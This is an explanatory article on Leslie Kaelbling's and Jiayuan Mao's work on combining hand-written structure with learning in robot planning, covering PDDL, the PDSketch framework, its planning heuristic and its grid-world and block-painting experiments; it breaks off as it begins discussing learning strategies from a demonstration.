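# Leslie Kaelbling and Jiayuan Mao on combining hand-written structure with learning in robot planning, including PDSketch

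## Planning models for robots and the question of what to build in

Robot planning means choosing a sequence of actions to reach a goal, such as getting a cup of tea onto the kitchen table. To choose well, a robot needs a model that predicts what its actions will do. Engineers have traditionally written these models by hand, but machine learning can produce them from data. Leslie Kaelbling, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), has argued since the 1990s that engineers should fix part of the structure and let the robot learn the rest.

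Kaelbling's collaborators on this work include the MIT roboticist Tomás Lozano-Pérez and the MIT cognitive scientist Joshua Tenenbaum. Jiayuan Mao wrote her doctoral thesis under Tenenbaum and Kaelbling, and the University of Pennsylvania's *Our Faculty* page now lists her as an assistant professor.

### The robot factory

Kaelbling thinks of the engineer as a "robot factory", meaning a factory that makes robots. In her February 2020 MIT talk, *Doing for robots what nature did for us*, she remarked that audiences have taken the phrase to mean factory robots. The factory has to program each robot before knowing which house it will go to. Her test case is making tea in any kitchen, where the robot has to find the water and the leaves in a room its makers never saw.

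Kaelbling and Lozano-Pérez (2025), in *Rationally Engineering Rational Robots*, write the factory's problem as a formula. The best program is

```
π* = argmax_π  Σ_w  V(π, w) P(w)
```

Here w is one world the robot might end up in, including the state of the house, the robot's goal there, and the laws that govern what happens when it acts. P(w) is the probability of that world. The program π takes in everything the robot has sensed and done so far and returns the next action. V(π, w) is how much people value the results of running π in w. The Σ adds up value times probability over all possible worlds, and the argmax picks the program with the highest total.

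Suppose nine houses in ten have an electric kettle and the rest have a pan on a stove. A program that always succeeds with kettles and always fails with stoves scores 0.9 on average. A more general program that succeeds 95% of the time with either scores 0.95, so the factory should ship that one. If only one house in a hundred had a stove, the kettle program would score 0.99 and be the better choice. Kaelbling made the same point in the talk, saying that an engineer can write a very specific program for a robot with one fixed job on an assembly line, but that it is much less obvious what to write for a robot that has to work in all the houses in the world.

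When someone in the audience asked about worst cases, she agreed that a plain average was a lazy choice. Doing very well in one house should not excuse a robot for burning down another, so a more risk-averse measure could replace the average.

Kaelbling likes this framing because it ought to end what she calls the religious arguments in AI, such as whether a robot must use reinforcement learning or must have nothing built in. Given P and V, some program is best, and whatever it needs is built into it. This seems right but of limited use, because nobody can write down P(w) for all the world's kitchens, and even with P(w) the engineers would still have to find the program. Kaelbling conceded both points and said that researchers are mostly fighting about how to find the program.

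### Transition models, planners and policies

A *transition model* (or world model) is a function that predicts the next state of the world from the current state and an action. For a robot in a kitchen, it would predict that tipping a full kettle over an empty mug will fill the mug. A *planner* is a search program that uses the transition model to find a sequence of actions that reaches a goal. It might find that the robot has to fill the kettle, switch it on, wait and then pour. A *policy* maps the robot's observations and goal directly to the next action, without a search. If the kettle is hot and the mug is empty, it outputs "pour".

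(Kaelbling and Lozano-Pérez call the π in their formula a policy too, but in a broader sense. Any program counts, including one that runs a planner inside.)

A planner has to compute while the robot waits, which is a real drawback. But a transition model isn't tied to any one goal, so the prediction about tipping the kettle is just as useful when the owner wants hot water in a bucket.

An *inductive bias* is an assumption built into a learning system that makes it favour some generalizations over others. A robot that has practised only with white mugs has no data on blue ones. If its designers built in the assumption that colour doesn't affect pouring, the robot will pour into a blue mug as it would into a white one. Without some such assumption, no amount of practice with white mugs can determine how the robot should pour into a blue one.

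The traditional way to supply a transition model is to write it out in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), which Drew McDermott and colleagues developed in 1998 so that planners could compete on the same problems. A simple PDDL action for pouring might look like this:

```
(:action pour
  :parameters (?k ?m)
  :precondition (and (holding ?k) (hot ?k) (empty ?m))
  :effect (and (full ?m) (not (empty ?m))))
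```

The parameters ?k and ?m stand for any two objects. Words such as "holding" and "empty" are *predicates*, named properties of objects or relations among them. The precondition lists what must be true before the robot can pour, and the effect lists what changes. *PDDLStream* (2018), which presents a planning framework from Kaelbling and Lozano-Pérez's group, has the standard definition of what it means to apply such an action. The state I is a set of facts, and the new state is

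```
(I \ eff⁻) ∪ eff⁺
```

The next state is the current set of facts, minus those the action makes false (eff⁻), plus those it makes true (eff⁺). For example, pouring in the state {holding(kettle), hot(kettle), empty(mug)} removes empty(mug) and adds full(mug). The other facts stay the same.

The action above is also wrong in ways that are easy to miss. It would let the robot pour a hot frying pan into an empty drawer, and the kettle would never run out. A programmer can fix each of these errors, but a kitchen has many of them. In *PDSketch*, Mao, Lozano-Pérez and colleagues (2023) describe writing actions by hand as laborious and very hard to get right. Their example is a rule for moving an object into a container. The programmer has to state that the object's new position is the container's position plus an offset of exactly 0.1 in the third coordinate, and that a block takes on the container's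 colour if the container is a painting machine.

Even careful engineers can't write every part of a model by hand. Somebody has to supply a function that decides from camera pixels whether a mug is empty, and engineers are bad at writing such functions. Kaelbling said in the talk, for example, that nobody can write a face detector by hand. Other effects depend on physical details that nobody can state exactly. Whether the tea ends up in the mug depends on the two vessels' relative position, shapes and sizes, and on how the robot is holding the one it pours from. For a real robot that poured and scooped chickpeas, Kaelbling's group listed such variables by hand, then had the robot learn which combinations of values led to success. Two of her students had to pick up the spilled chickpeas after every attempt, so the group had good reason to want a method that learns from few examples.

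### From pixels to objects: a ladder of transition models

Engineers who can't write the whole transition model can still choose the form of a learned one. Kaelbling and Lozano-Pérez describe four forms, each assuming more about the world than the last.

1. **Image to image.** The model takes a camera image and an action and predicts the next image. It needs a large amount of data, and the predicted images tend to get worse as the model runs repeatedly on its own output. Kaelbling and Lozano-Pérez also find it hard to imagine anyone planning a trip out for coffee pixel by pixel.
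2. **Latent vector.** The model first compresses the image into a shorter list of numbers, called a latent vector, and predicts the next list from the current one. This cuts the data requirement substantially. But it doesn't help a planner, because the numbers have no separate meanings that a search could exploit. The planner can only try actions forward from the current state, which is hopeless when there are many actions or the goal is many steps away, unless something else guides the search.
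3. **Factored.** *Factoring* splits the state into separate variables, such as the indoor temperature, the outdoor temperature and the number of people in the house, and gives each one its own prediction rule. Each rule may still look at the entire previous state. Engineers can now add a variable without disturbing what the model has already learned, and some planners can use the split to work out for themselves which states to examine first.
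4. **Sparse and factored.** This form adds two assumptions. *Sparsity* means that an action changes only a few of the variables. *Locality* means that each new value depends on only a few old ones.

Kaelbling and Lozano-Pérez illustrate the last form with the rule that, if a room's heater is running, the new temperature is some function f of the old temperature and whether the window is open. The rule leaves out everything else, such as the number of people in the house and the state of the kettle. Leaving variables out should make the rule easier to learn. With ten yes-or-no variables, a table giving the next value of one of them for every possible previous state has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 rows for each action. If that value depends on only two variables, the table has four rows, which a robot can fill in with far less experience.

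They say in summary that each form allows more efficient learning than the last, but when discussing the third step they grant that factoring alone may not. The large savings seem to come from assuming sparsity and locality, and factoring matters mostly because neither assumption makes sense until the state has separate parts.

The models on the ladder so far describe the world as a fixed list of variables, which suits a kitchen poorly because the number of objects in it changes from day to day. Kaelbling and Lozano-Pérez therefore attach the variables to objects, so that each object has properties, such as its position, and pairs of objects have relations, such as one containing the other. This lets them use *lifting*, which means writing a rule about objects in general so that it applies to any number of them. In their example, for all objects A and B, if A contains B and B is light, then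 moving A also moves B. The robot learns the details once, perhaps from a bowl and a spoon, and can apply them to a box of tea bags.

PDDL actions are already lifted, because ?k and ?m can stand for any objects, and sparse by default, because any fact the effect doesn't mention stays the same. Kaelbling and Lozano-Pérez note that their lifted and factored model corresponds to PDDL when all the properties and relations take discrete values. So a researcher who starts from raw images and keeps adding assumptions gets a model close to the one classical planning researchers started with, except that trained neural networks can now supply the tests and updates.

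Mao and colleagues use two of these words slightly differently, though they have much the same facts in mind. For them, locality is about objects (picking one up off a table affects only the robot and that object, and depends on only a few others nearby) and sparsity is about properties (the object's position changes, but its colour doesn't).

The fourth form assumes only that a sparse structure exists, without specifying which variables depend on which. An engineer could write those dependencies down or leave them for the robot to discover.

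### What else is like convolution?

Kaelbling became interested in robot learning while working at SRI, a research institute in California, after her undergraduate degree. Her job was to write a program that would drive a robot down the corridors using sonar. For weeks, the robot kept crashing and she kept changing the program. The program eventually worked, but Kaelbling said in 2020 that she was the one who had learned to navigate a hallway by sonar. She decided that she never wanted to be in that loop again and that the robot should do the learning.

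She went on to write her doctoral thesis on reinforcement learning, in which a machine learns by trial and error from rewards. By 1995 she no longer thought this would be enough by itself. On a slide from that year, she called it a "romantic ideal" that a "big pile of circuitry" could learn to be an intelligent agent. She thought engineers would have to build in a good deal of the structure and leave the agent a number of small, well-defined things to learn. She showed the slide again in the 2020 talk and said she still believed it. She also showed her conclusions from a 1997 conference talk, which were that learning algorithms had made major progress but did not directly yield autonomous agents, and that human insight had to complement them. She thought she could have used the same slide in 2020, though by then it was clearer to her that the insight should take the form of biases in the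 algorithms and in the structure of what the robot learns.

Holding a view for 25 years isn't evidence for it, and the talk contains few controlled comparisons. The talk is more useful for the distinction it draws between two jobs that are both called reinforcement learning.

Learning *in the wild* happens in the customer's house. Every collision there does harm, so the right measure is the total reward from the start, including early mistakes. Learning *in the factory* happens before delivery, usually in a simulator. The engineers know enough about the task to simulate it but not enough to write the policy, so the learning algorithm acts as a kind of compiler that turns the simulator into a policy. Simulated crashes do no harm, so the right measure is the amount of computation needed to get a good policy. Kaelbling complained that most papers were really about learning in the factory but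 counted interactions with the simulated world, as though those were the thing to minimize.

In the 2025 chapter, Kaelbling and Lozano-Pérez put a stage called mind design before both of these, in which people choose the overall structure of the robot's software. They give people this job because human engineers are good at specifying algorithms and the general structure of a domain, but relatively poor at specifying detailed parameter values.

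Kaelbling's model example of this division of labour is convolution. A convolutional layer in a vision system slides a small filter across the whole image and applies the same weights at every position. The engineer builds in the sliding, which assumes that a pattern means the same thing wherever it appears, and the system learns the weights from data. Kaelbling said almost everybody has become comfortable with this because it makes sense as signal processing and because brains seem to do something similar. She asked what ten other things like this there might be, which engineers could build in with some confidence while leaving the parameters to learning. Her candidates included the idea that the robot is a moving body in space, reasoning forward and backward with models, and abstraction over objects, though she said she wasn't particularly committed to the list.

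Kaelbling and Lozano-Pérez had spent several years building a robot system by hand, without machine learning, to find out which mechanisms were worth keeping. It could move a soup can out of the way to put a box in its place, push a box that was too big to grasp, and pick up oil bottles to find out which one was full. When showing the video, Kaelbling conceded that five undergraduates could make the robot do any one of these things better, but pointed out that a single program did all of them. The system's models needed so much tweaking, though, that she called the approach unsustainable. She wanted to keep the "bones" of the system and replace the hand-tuned models with learned ones.

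PDSketch is one answer to Kaelbling's question about what to build in. A programmer writes the outline of a transition model, and neural networks fill in the rest. Mao and colleagues compare writing this outline to choosing the kernel sizes of a convolutional network, which set how large a patch of the image each filter covers. The comparison is fair, but it leaves out how much more the programmer has to know to write an outline. Convolution relies on one assumption about images in general, whereas a programmer using PDSketch has to specify what each particular action changes and what those changes depend on.

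## How PDSketch turns a partly written program into a planning model

### One action, written two ways

Mao and colleagues use the name move-into for their rule about putting an object into a container. In Python, an ordinary programming language, and with the variable names spelled out, the full hand-written rule looks like this:

```
def move_into(obj, container):
    obj.pose = container.pose + [0, 0, 0.1]
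    if is_block(obj) and is_painter(container):
        obj.color = container.color
```

The pose here is the object's position. The sketch of the same rule keeps the layout and drops the contents:

```
def move_into(obj, container):
    obj.prop1 = ??(container.prop1)
    if ??(obj, container):
        obj.prop2 = ??(container.prop2)
```

Each ?? is a blank for a neural network to fill. The programmer still specifies that the action changes at most two properties of the object and nothing else in the world, that the new prop1 depends only on the container's prop1, and that prop2 changes only if some test on the two objects returns true. But the programmer no longer has to know the 0.1 offset, which containers paint objects, or what colour the object ends up.

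The Python is only for illustration. PDSketch extends PDDL, partly so that programmers can reuse the many planning domains already written in it. In *Supplementary Material for PDSketch*, Mao, Lozano-Pérez and colleagues give the definition of move-into that they used in their simulated Painting Factory. The programmer sets the object's position to the container's and leaves only two blanks, both about appearance. One computes from the container's appearance whether the object's appearance changes, and the other computes the new appearance, also from the container alone.

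So the programmer has assumed that a block's old colour has no effect on its new one. This is true of the bowls in the Painting Factory, but not of paint in general. In a similar example from Lozano-Pérez and Kaelbling's project slides, *Flexible manipulation without prior shape models*, pressing a button makes a machine mix its own colour with that of whatever is inside. For that machine, the programmer has to give the blank both colours as inputs.

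Blanks can also stand for perception. To define "yellow", the programmer writes that an object's colour is an unknown function of its image, and its yellowness an unknown function of its colour. The colour is a vector and the yellowness is a score from 0 to 1. After writing the sketch, the programmer chooses a type of network for each blank, such as a convolutional network for images. The same network is used for every object in the scene, so a robot that has learned "yellow" from some blocks can apply it to others.

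### How much to write down

The language doesn't fix how much the programmer has to specify. Mao and colleagues show the range with the "forward" action in BabyAI, a simulated grid world where an agent carries out instructions such as "pick up a blue key". Going forward moves the agent by one cell unless something is in the way. In simplified notation, a detailed sketch is

```
forward(robot):
    if there is no x such that obstacle(x) and facing(robot, x):
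        robot.position = ??(robot.position, robot.direction)
```

The predicates "obstacle" and "facing" have blanks of their own, so the system has to learn which kinds of object block the way and what it means to face one. But it doesn't have to discover that blocking is what matters. A programmer who is less sure of the rule can write

```
forward(robot):
    robot.position = ??(robot.position, robot.direction,
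                        features of every object the robot is facing)
```

Now the network has to learn for itself that some objects stop the robot. It also has to accept a varying number of inputs, so Mao and colleagues use a graph neural network, a type of network that can process any number of objects. At the far end of the range is what they call "mysterious-action":

```
mysterious-action(robot):
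    robot.position  = ??(everything)
    robot.direction = ??(everything)
    for every object x:
        x.position = ??(everything)
        x.features = ??(everything)
```

Anything may change, and every change may depend on the position and features of everything else. The only structure left is the division of the world into a robot and some objects.

If the programmer leaves out a dependency that matters, training cannot add it. The supplement seems to contain an example. Its definition of "facing" has a blank that takes the positions of the robot and the object but not the robot's direction, so a network filling that blank must give the same answer whichever way the robot turns. This is probably an error in the write-up rather than in the code, but the mistake is easy to make, and a programmer might take a while to work out why the trained model was failing.

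### Soft conditions and soft logic

To train a neural network, an algorithm computes how a slight change in each weight would change the error, then adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. An ordinary "if" statement blocks this because its result doesn't change until the condition flips from false to true.

PDSketch therefore blends the two outcomes. In another version of move-into, some containers make objects wet. Let w be the object's current wetness, w′ the wetness it would have if the container did wet it, and c the network's score for whether this is that kind of container. The updated wetness is

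```
c·w′ + (1 − c)·w
```

With w = 0.2, w′ = 1.0 and c = 0.9, this gives 0.9 × 1.0 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.92. The model predicts a nearly soaked object. Suppose the object in fact stayed at 0.2. The prediction changes by w′ − w = 0.8 for each unit of change in c, so training can reduce the error by lowering c. In this way the system can learn which containers wet things without anyone labelling them. (In general w is a vector, but the formula is the same.)

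Goals need similar treatment. The programmer or user writes them in first-order logic, which has "and", "or", "not", "for all" and "there exists". PDSketch replaces true and false with scores between 0 and 1, and computes "not p" as 1 − p, "and" as the minimum and "or" as the maximum. "For all" is a minimum over the objects and "there exists" is a maximum. Take the goal "some purple block is in the box", with two blocks on the table:

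| Block | Purple | In the box | Both (minimum) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.95 | 0.2 |

The highest value in the last column is 0.3, so the goal's score is 0.3. Block A is purple but probably outside the box, and block B is in the box but probably not purple. If the robot puts A in the box and A's score for being there rises to 0.9, the goal's score also rises to 0.9.

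One drawback of using minimum and maximum is that a single number determines the result. In the table, that number is A's 0.3 for being in the box, so training on this scene adjusts only that score. If the goal was in fact satisfied because B is purple and the network misjudged its colour, training adjusts the wrong score. Other examples would presumably correct this, which suggests that the system needs some variety in its data.

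### What the system learns from

The training data are recorded runs, each containing the sequence of states, the robot's actions, a goal, and a yes-or-no label at every step for whether the goal held. The runs don't have to be efficient or even successful, but they should cover how the world behaves. Nobody has to label the individual predicates. For example, the system is told whether a goal mentioning "purple" was satisfied, but not which objects are purple.

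An encoder E turns each raw state s into the variables that the sketch uses. T is the transition model, a is an action, g is the goal, eval is the soft score of a goal, and succ is the yes-or-no label. Training then minimizes

```
Σ over runs [ Σᵢ BCE( eval(g, E(sᵢ)), succᵢ )  +  Σᵢ L1( T(E(sᵢ), aᵢ), E(sᵢ₊₁) ) ]
```

The BCE (binary cross-entropy) term penalizes wrong judgements about whether the goal was satisfied. A score of 0.3 gives a penalty of −ln 0.7 ≈ 0.36 if the goal was not satisfied and −ln 0.3 ≈ 1.20 if it was. The L1 term penalizes wrong predictions of the next state by summing the absolute differences between the predicted variables and those the encoder computes from what actually happened next.

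Because the L1 term compares variables with other variables, the system never has to reconstruct the image. The encoder can discard details such as wood grain and shadows, as long as the remaining variables are enough to judge goals and to predict their own values one step ahead. If the encoder passed images through unchanged and the sketch had no predicates, the same formula would train the model to predict the next image of each object, which is much harder and mostly irrelevant to the goal.

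An encoder can trivially minimize the L1 term by giving every state the same variables, which makes the next state perfectly predictable. The BCE term prevents this, since identical variables can't match labels that change from no to yes during a run. Mao and colleagues also add a "lookahead" term that combines the two kinds of error, to keep training away from such solutions.

The drawback is that the model may keep only what the training goals require. A robot trained on goals about colour and position does not need to represent weight. It can handle new goals that recombine learned predicates, such as "all the blocks are purple" after training on single blocks, but a goal about weight needs a new grounding.

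### Searching for a plan

Once training has filled the blanks, the planner can start from any state. It tries each action with each combination of objects, uses the transition model to predict the resulting states, and continues from those until it finds a state where the goal scores above 0.5. With five blocks and four containers, there are 20 ways to apply move-into, which gives 160,000 sequences of four such actions. Some actions also take a position, and there are infinitely many positions, so Mao and colleagues use a technique from PDDLStream to sample a limited set of candidates before the search, such as on top of or to the left of where an object starts.

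To avoid trying every possible plan, PDSketch uses A*, a standard search algorithm. For each state it has reached, A* adds the cost of getting there to a heuristic, which is an estimate of the remaining cost to the goal, and then continues from the state with the lowest total. A good heuristic can make the search much shorter, but the planner needs a way to get one for a goal that the robot has never seen before.

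PDSketch uses the hFF heuristic from the FF planner, which Hoffmann and Nebel (2011) describe in *The FF Planning System*. The heuristic solves an easier version of the problem and counts the actions in the solution. In PDDL, the easier version ignores everything that actions make false, so after the robot pours the tea, the mug is both full and empty. PDSketch does the equivalent by letting a variable hold several values at once.

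To see how the heuristic works, suppose a red block is on the table and the goal is for it to be purple and in the box.

1. Apply every possible action, adding new values without removing old ones. After one round, the block is on the table, in the purple bowl and in the box, and it is both red and purple.
2. Stop when every part of the goal is true somewhere among these values. Here that takes one round.
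3. Trace back which actions produced the values the goal needs. Moving the block into the bowl made it purple, and moving it into the box put it there.
4. Count those actions. The estimate is 2, which is correct.

The estimate can also be too low. If the goal is for the block to be purple and back where it started, hFF gives 1, because in the easier problem the block never stops being at its starting place. But the calculation takes polynomial time, meaning that the time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, so the planner can repeat it at every state. hFF also counts shared steps only once. In Hoffmann and Nebel's example, two goals each need one action after a common first step. An older heuristic that adds up the steps for each goal separately gives 4, while hFF gives the correct answer of 3.

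Kaelbling's group had used hFF on robots before. *FFRob* (Garrett, Lozano-Pérez and Kaelbling, 2016) extended it to geometric conditions, such as whether the robot can reach a place with other objects in the way. PDSketch poses a further problem because its variables are continuous and its rules are neural networks. The "every value so far" in step 1 requires a finite list of values.

Mao and colleagues solve this by building a coarse copy of the trained model. They divide each continuous variable into a fixed number of bins, for example 128, and replace each vector with the nearest entry in a learned list of typical vectors. They then fit decision trees (nested yes-or-no rules) to imitate each network. In BabyAI, one rule is that an object is red if its features fall under code 3, 10, 14 or 16. Another is that a robot in position 12 facing direction 3 will move to position 4. The rules can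 also be lifted, as in "there is no object of type 9 in front of the robot".

Factoring keeps the coarse model manageable. Suppose an object has one of 7 horizontal positions, 7 vertical positions, 6 colours and 4 shapes. The model needs 7 + 7 + 6 + 4 = 24 codes if each property has its own variable, but 7 × 7 × 6 × 4 = 1,176 if one vector holds them all. A single vector for two objects would need 1,176², or about 1.4 million. Letting that single variable hold several values at once would also gain nothing, because each value is already a complete state. The structure that the programmer wrote to help learning therefore also makes the heuristic possible.

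Mao and colleagues have to train the list of typical vectors and fit the trees, so it is a little generous to say that they get the heuristic "without any additional learning". More importantly, they don't need any more training for a new goal. They also describe a cruder version that skips the bins and trees and assumes that once an action has changed a variable, the variable can pass any test. In an example where two objects each need three actions, the binned version gives the right total of 6 and the crude one gives 2.

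The coarse model only affects the order in which the search examines states. The neural transition model still predicts every step of the plan, so rounding errors in the bins can't introduce a false step. Mao and colleagues conclude that the approximations don't affect the algorithm's correctness. That seems right if "correct" means that any plan the search returns reaches the goal according to the neural model, but the plan may not be the shortest. A* guarantees the shortest plan only if the heuristic never overestimates, and Helmert and Röger (2025), in *D8. Delete Relaxation*, lecture notes from the University of Basel, include a theorem that hFF has no such guarantee. It counts the actions in some solution to the easier problem, not necessarily the shortest one. If a cup and a plate are on a tray and both have to go in the sink, hFF might count two separate moves when tipping the tray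 would move both. Always finding the shortest solution would fix this, but Hoffmann and Nebel note that the problem is NP-hard, so there is no known efficient method.

Worse, the coarse model could cause a planner to miss a plan that exists. This could happen if a decision tree imitates its network badly, making a reachable goal look unreachable from some state, and the planner discards that state.

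### What PDSketch takes for granted

PDSketch needs a separate vision system to find the objects and track them over time, and the set of objects has to stay the same throughout a task. In both simulated worlds, PDSketch also receives each object's coordinates directly, so its learned perception mostly covers properties such as colour and type rather than location.

Each action in the sketch also needs a low-level policy that carries it out, such as a routine for picking up a block and putting it down somewhere. Engineers can write these policies or train them beforehand, but PDSketch doesn't learn them. In PDSketch, a precondition determines whether the routine can run at all, while a condition inside an effect determines whether running it changes anything in the world. The robot should learn preconditions from whether the routine signals that it can run, and conditional effects from what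 happens afterwards.

Finally, the transition model predicts a single next state. Mao and colleagues accept that the world may be mildly random or partly hidden, but they look for the best deterministic approximation. This is reasonable for putting a block in a bowl but less so for stacking, where the same movement sometimes works and sometimes knocks the tower over.

They acknowledge two gaps. One is the lack of hierarchy. A plan is a flat list of actions, so making tea and then washing up requires one long search rather than two short ones. Lozano-Pérez and Kaelbling's slides show a partial remedy, in which a programmer defines a macro such as "hook and grasp". The planner treats it as one action during the search, then expands it into four: pick up a tool, push the target with it, put the tool down and pick up the target.

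The other gap is that PDSketch can't discover new factorizations. If the programmer has put colour and wetness in one variable, the system won't learn to separate them. This gap matters more for Kaelbling's programme because people must still decide what the variables are. The slides describe programming the overall structure as "usually easy", while the paper acknowledges that PDSketch may require more expertise from programmers than other approaches do, or at least a different kind. It could be easy for a grid world but require that expertise for a kitchen.

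### Writing down strategies as well

*Hybrid Declarative-Imperative Representations for Hybrid Discrete-Continuous Decision-Making* (Mao, Tenenbaum and colleagues, 2024) extends the approach from describing how the world works to describing how the robot should look for a plan. In its language, CDL, a programmer writes rules for achieving goals, and each rule can mix fixed steps with subgoals that a planner called Crow has to work out. One example is a robot that has to reach a spot behind movable obstacles. The simplest program picks a path, clears everything off it and then drives. This is fast, but it fails if the robot can't clear the whole path before setting off. A more flexible program marks some subgoals as "promotable", which lets Crow reorder and interleave them. It solved all three test problems, but took longer on the easy one. The programmer can also write "commit", which makes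 Crow keep the first solution it finds to part of a problem. A PDDL action corresponds to a rule in which all the preconditions are promotable, so ordinary planning is the case where the programmer gives the least advice about the search. CDL still assumes deterministic effects, a separate vision system and a robot that can observe the whole state. People wrote all the rules in the paper by hand, but Mao and colleagues suggest that later systems could learn parts of them, including which subgoals to interleave and when to commit.

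## Experiments on how much hand-written structure helps

### Three sketches of one grid world

Mao and colleagues first tested PDSketch in BabyAI, the grid world with the "forward" action. The agent starts in the middle of a 7×7 grid and gets a goal such as "go to a red box" or "open a red door". They trained all the systems in worlds with 4 doors and 4 objects, then tested them in such worlds and in worlds with 6 doors and 8 objects, where more things can block the agent's way.

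They wrote three sketches of this world:

- Base is close to "mysterious-action". It assumes only that the world consists of a robot and some objects, and it treats each object as a single vector.
- Abs separates position from appearance and adds the predicate "facing", so that going forward depends only on the robot and whatever it is facing. The system still has to learn both "facing" and which objects are obstacles.
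- Rob contains the movement rules. The programmer supplies the function that computes which cell the robot is facing, and the system also receives the information about which objects are obstacles. It only has to learn to recognize the objects named in the goals.

The comparison included two methods that need no sketch. Behaviour cloning trains a policy to copy the actions in demonstrations. DreamerV2 learns a transition model from images and uses it to train a policy, so it doesn't search for a plan when given a goal. The table gives the fraction of tasks each method solved.

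| Method | 4 doors, 4 objects | 6 doors, 8 objects |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.82 | 0.62 |
| Abs | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Rob | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Behaviour cloning | 0.93 | 0.79 |
| DreamerV2 | 0.96 | 0.79 |

Base did worse than both baselines in both columns, so learning a transition model and planning with it was not enough to beat them. Base did worse than DreamerV2 despite having a division of the world into objects, which DreamerV2 lacked. With the extra structure in Abs, the same approach beat both baselines, and its performance barely dropped in the larger worlds.

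The learning curves suggest why. With one object in the world, Base and Abs learned the movement rules about equally fast. With four objects, Abs learned faster, and Base's rules were still wrong at the end of training. This is what one would expect if the hard part is working out which of several objects matters.

Mao and colleagues give most of the credit to "facing", which they describe as a tiny amount of additional structure. But Abs also separates position from appearance, and they didn't test either change without the other. The goals also use "facing". In the supplement, "go to a red box" means the robot is facing something that is red and a box. The labels for that goal therefore help to train "facing", and the transition model can reuse the trained predicate. A predicate that appears in no goal might be harder to learn.

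### How much data it saves

In a second experiment, Mao and colleagues varied the number of training episodes and averaged the results over three runs.

| Method | 100 episodes | 1,000 episodes | 10,000 episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.80 |
| Abs | 0.04 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Rob | 0.72 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Behaviour cloning | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.39 |

Abs did better with 1,000 episodes than Base with 10,000, so the added structure reduced the data needed by more than a factor of ten. Rob reached 0.72 after only 100 episodes, which indicates that recognizing objects is the easy part here and that most of the data is needed to learn how the robot moves.

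Mao and colleagues also conclude that methods without a model do noticeably worse when data are scarce, but at 100 episodes that is true only in comparison with Rob. Abs and Base both scored far below behaviour cloning, probably because one bad prediction can ruin a whole plan. If the model wrongly predicts that the robot can walk through a box, the planner may well return a route through it.

Behaviour cloning scored only 0.39 here with 10,000 episodes, but 0.93 in the main table. The paper doesn't explain the difference or state how many episodes the main table's methods trained on. The amount of data is probably not the reason, since the three sketches score almost the same in the main table as they do here with 10,000 episodes.

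A more likely reason is that the two experiments used different kinds of data. The dataset includes failures, which Mao and colleagues made by sending the agent to the wrong object and then having it take five random steps. They also tested Decision Transformer, another method that learns a policy from recorded runs. In the main experiment, it scored 0.91 when it trained only on successes and 0.32 when the data included failures. In the data study, it scored 0.30 with 10,000 episodes. So both baselines in the data study probably trained on the mixed data, while cloning in the main experiment probably trained only on successes.

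If that's right, the data study is somewhat unfair to cloning, because a cloned policy also copies the mistakes, while a transition model can learn as much from a walk to the wrong object as from a walk to the right one. Being able to learn from failures is an advantage of learning a model, but it is a different advantage from needing fewer demonstrations.

### When the robot gathers its own data

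Both experiments used recorded data. Mao and colleagues also let the system collect its own data by planning with its current model, carrying out the plan and training on the result. Trained this way, Rob reached 0.99 within 10,000 episodes. The published figure for PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, is 200,000 episodes, though PPO had to learn the movement rules that Rob was given.

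Abs and Base stayed at about 6%. Mao and colleagues attribute this to poor exploration, because a bad model rarely produces a working plan, so the robot rarely reaches a goal and gets few successes to learn from. They suggest adding random actions or replanning after a failure, but didn't try either.

This is a more serious problem for Kaelbling's programme than it looks from the number alone, because a robot in a customer's house has to learn from what it does there. In this experiment, the only sketch that performed adequately was one in which everything about movement was already written by hand.

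### Speeding up the search

To test whether the structure also makes planning faster, Mao and colleagues counted how many states A* examined with each of three heuristics. The "blind" heuristic gives 0 to states that satisfy the goal and 1 to all others. The second is a neural network trained on successful demonstrations. The third is the hFF estimate that PDSketch derives from the sketch and the trained model.

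At a success rate of 0.8, the derived heuristic was about five times more efficient than the learned one, measured in states. Calculating hFF at every state also takes time, so the saving in time could be smaller. All the runs used Abs, so they don't show how much of the gain depends on how the programmer divided up the variables.

### Painting blocks

In the Painting Factory, the robot arm picks up blocks with a suction gripper and paints them by putting them in bowls. Each training goal was to have two painted blocks in a brown box in some arrangement, such as a pink block to the left of a yellow one. A hand-written program supplied the demonstrations, all of which were successful.

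With 100 demonstrations, PDSketch solved 91% of the tasks, compared with 70% for behaviour cloning and 56% for Decision Transformer. With 1,000, the gap nearly closed on the task all three methods were trained on, with scores of 99%, 95% and 97% respectively.

The evidence for PDSketch is stronger on new goals. Without further training, it scored 0.99, 0.98 and 0.87 on three kinds of goal that involved more objects or new terms such as "all". The lowest score was for a task with stacking, where inaccurate movements can make a correct plan fail. Mao and colleagues give no baseline scores for these goals, so the size of the advantage is unknown. However, a policy trained only on pairs of blocks would probably struggle with a goal about "all the blocks".

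Some of the hand-written structure in this experiment was outside the sketch. For "on", "left" and "right", the programmers didn't use a general neural network. They wrote the formula

```
p(a on b) = σ( (‖pose(a) − pose(b) − θ‖² − γ) / τ )
```

Here θ is the usual offset between the two blocks, γ sets how far a block may be from that offset, and τ sets how sharply the score changes. τ has to be negative for the score to fall with distance. The function σ turns the result into a number between 0 and 1. Since θ has three coordinates, the system learns only five numbers for each relation. The baselines used graph neural networks without this formula, so the comparison measures the effect of the formula as well as the sketch.

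### What the PDSketch experiments leave open

Both worlds are small simulations, and PDSketch's designers wrote sketches that fit them. The results for Base show what happens when a sketch contains too few assumptions, but nobody tested a sketch with a false one, such as a "forward" action that ignores doors.

No one measured how long the sketches took to write. Kaelbling and Lozano-Pérez list the amount of engineering work first among their criteria for designing a robot, ahead of computation in the factory and performance after delivery. Abs needed at least 9,000 fewer simulated episodes than Base. Simulated episodes are easy to run, so whether the saving justified writing the sketch depends on how much of the programmer's time it took. With a physical robot, which can spill what it handles, even a much smaller saving could be worth a day's work.

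### Learning a strategy from one demonstration

A programmer can spend less time writing structure by hand if the robot can get some of it from a demonstration. Mao, Tenenbaum and colleagues tested this in *Learning Reusable Manipulation Strategies* (2023) with tricks such as using a soup ladle to pull a distant object closer.

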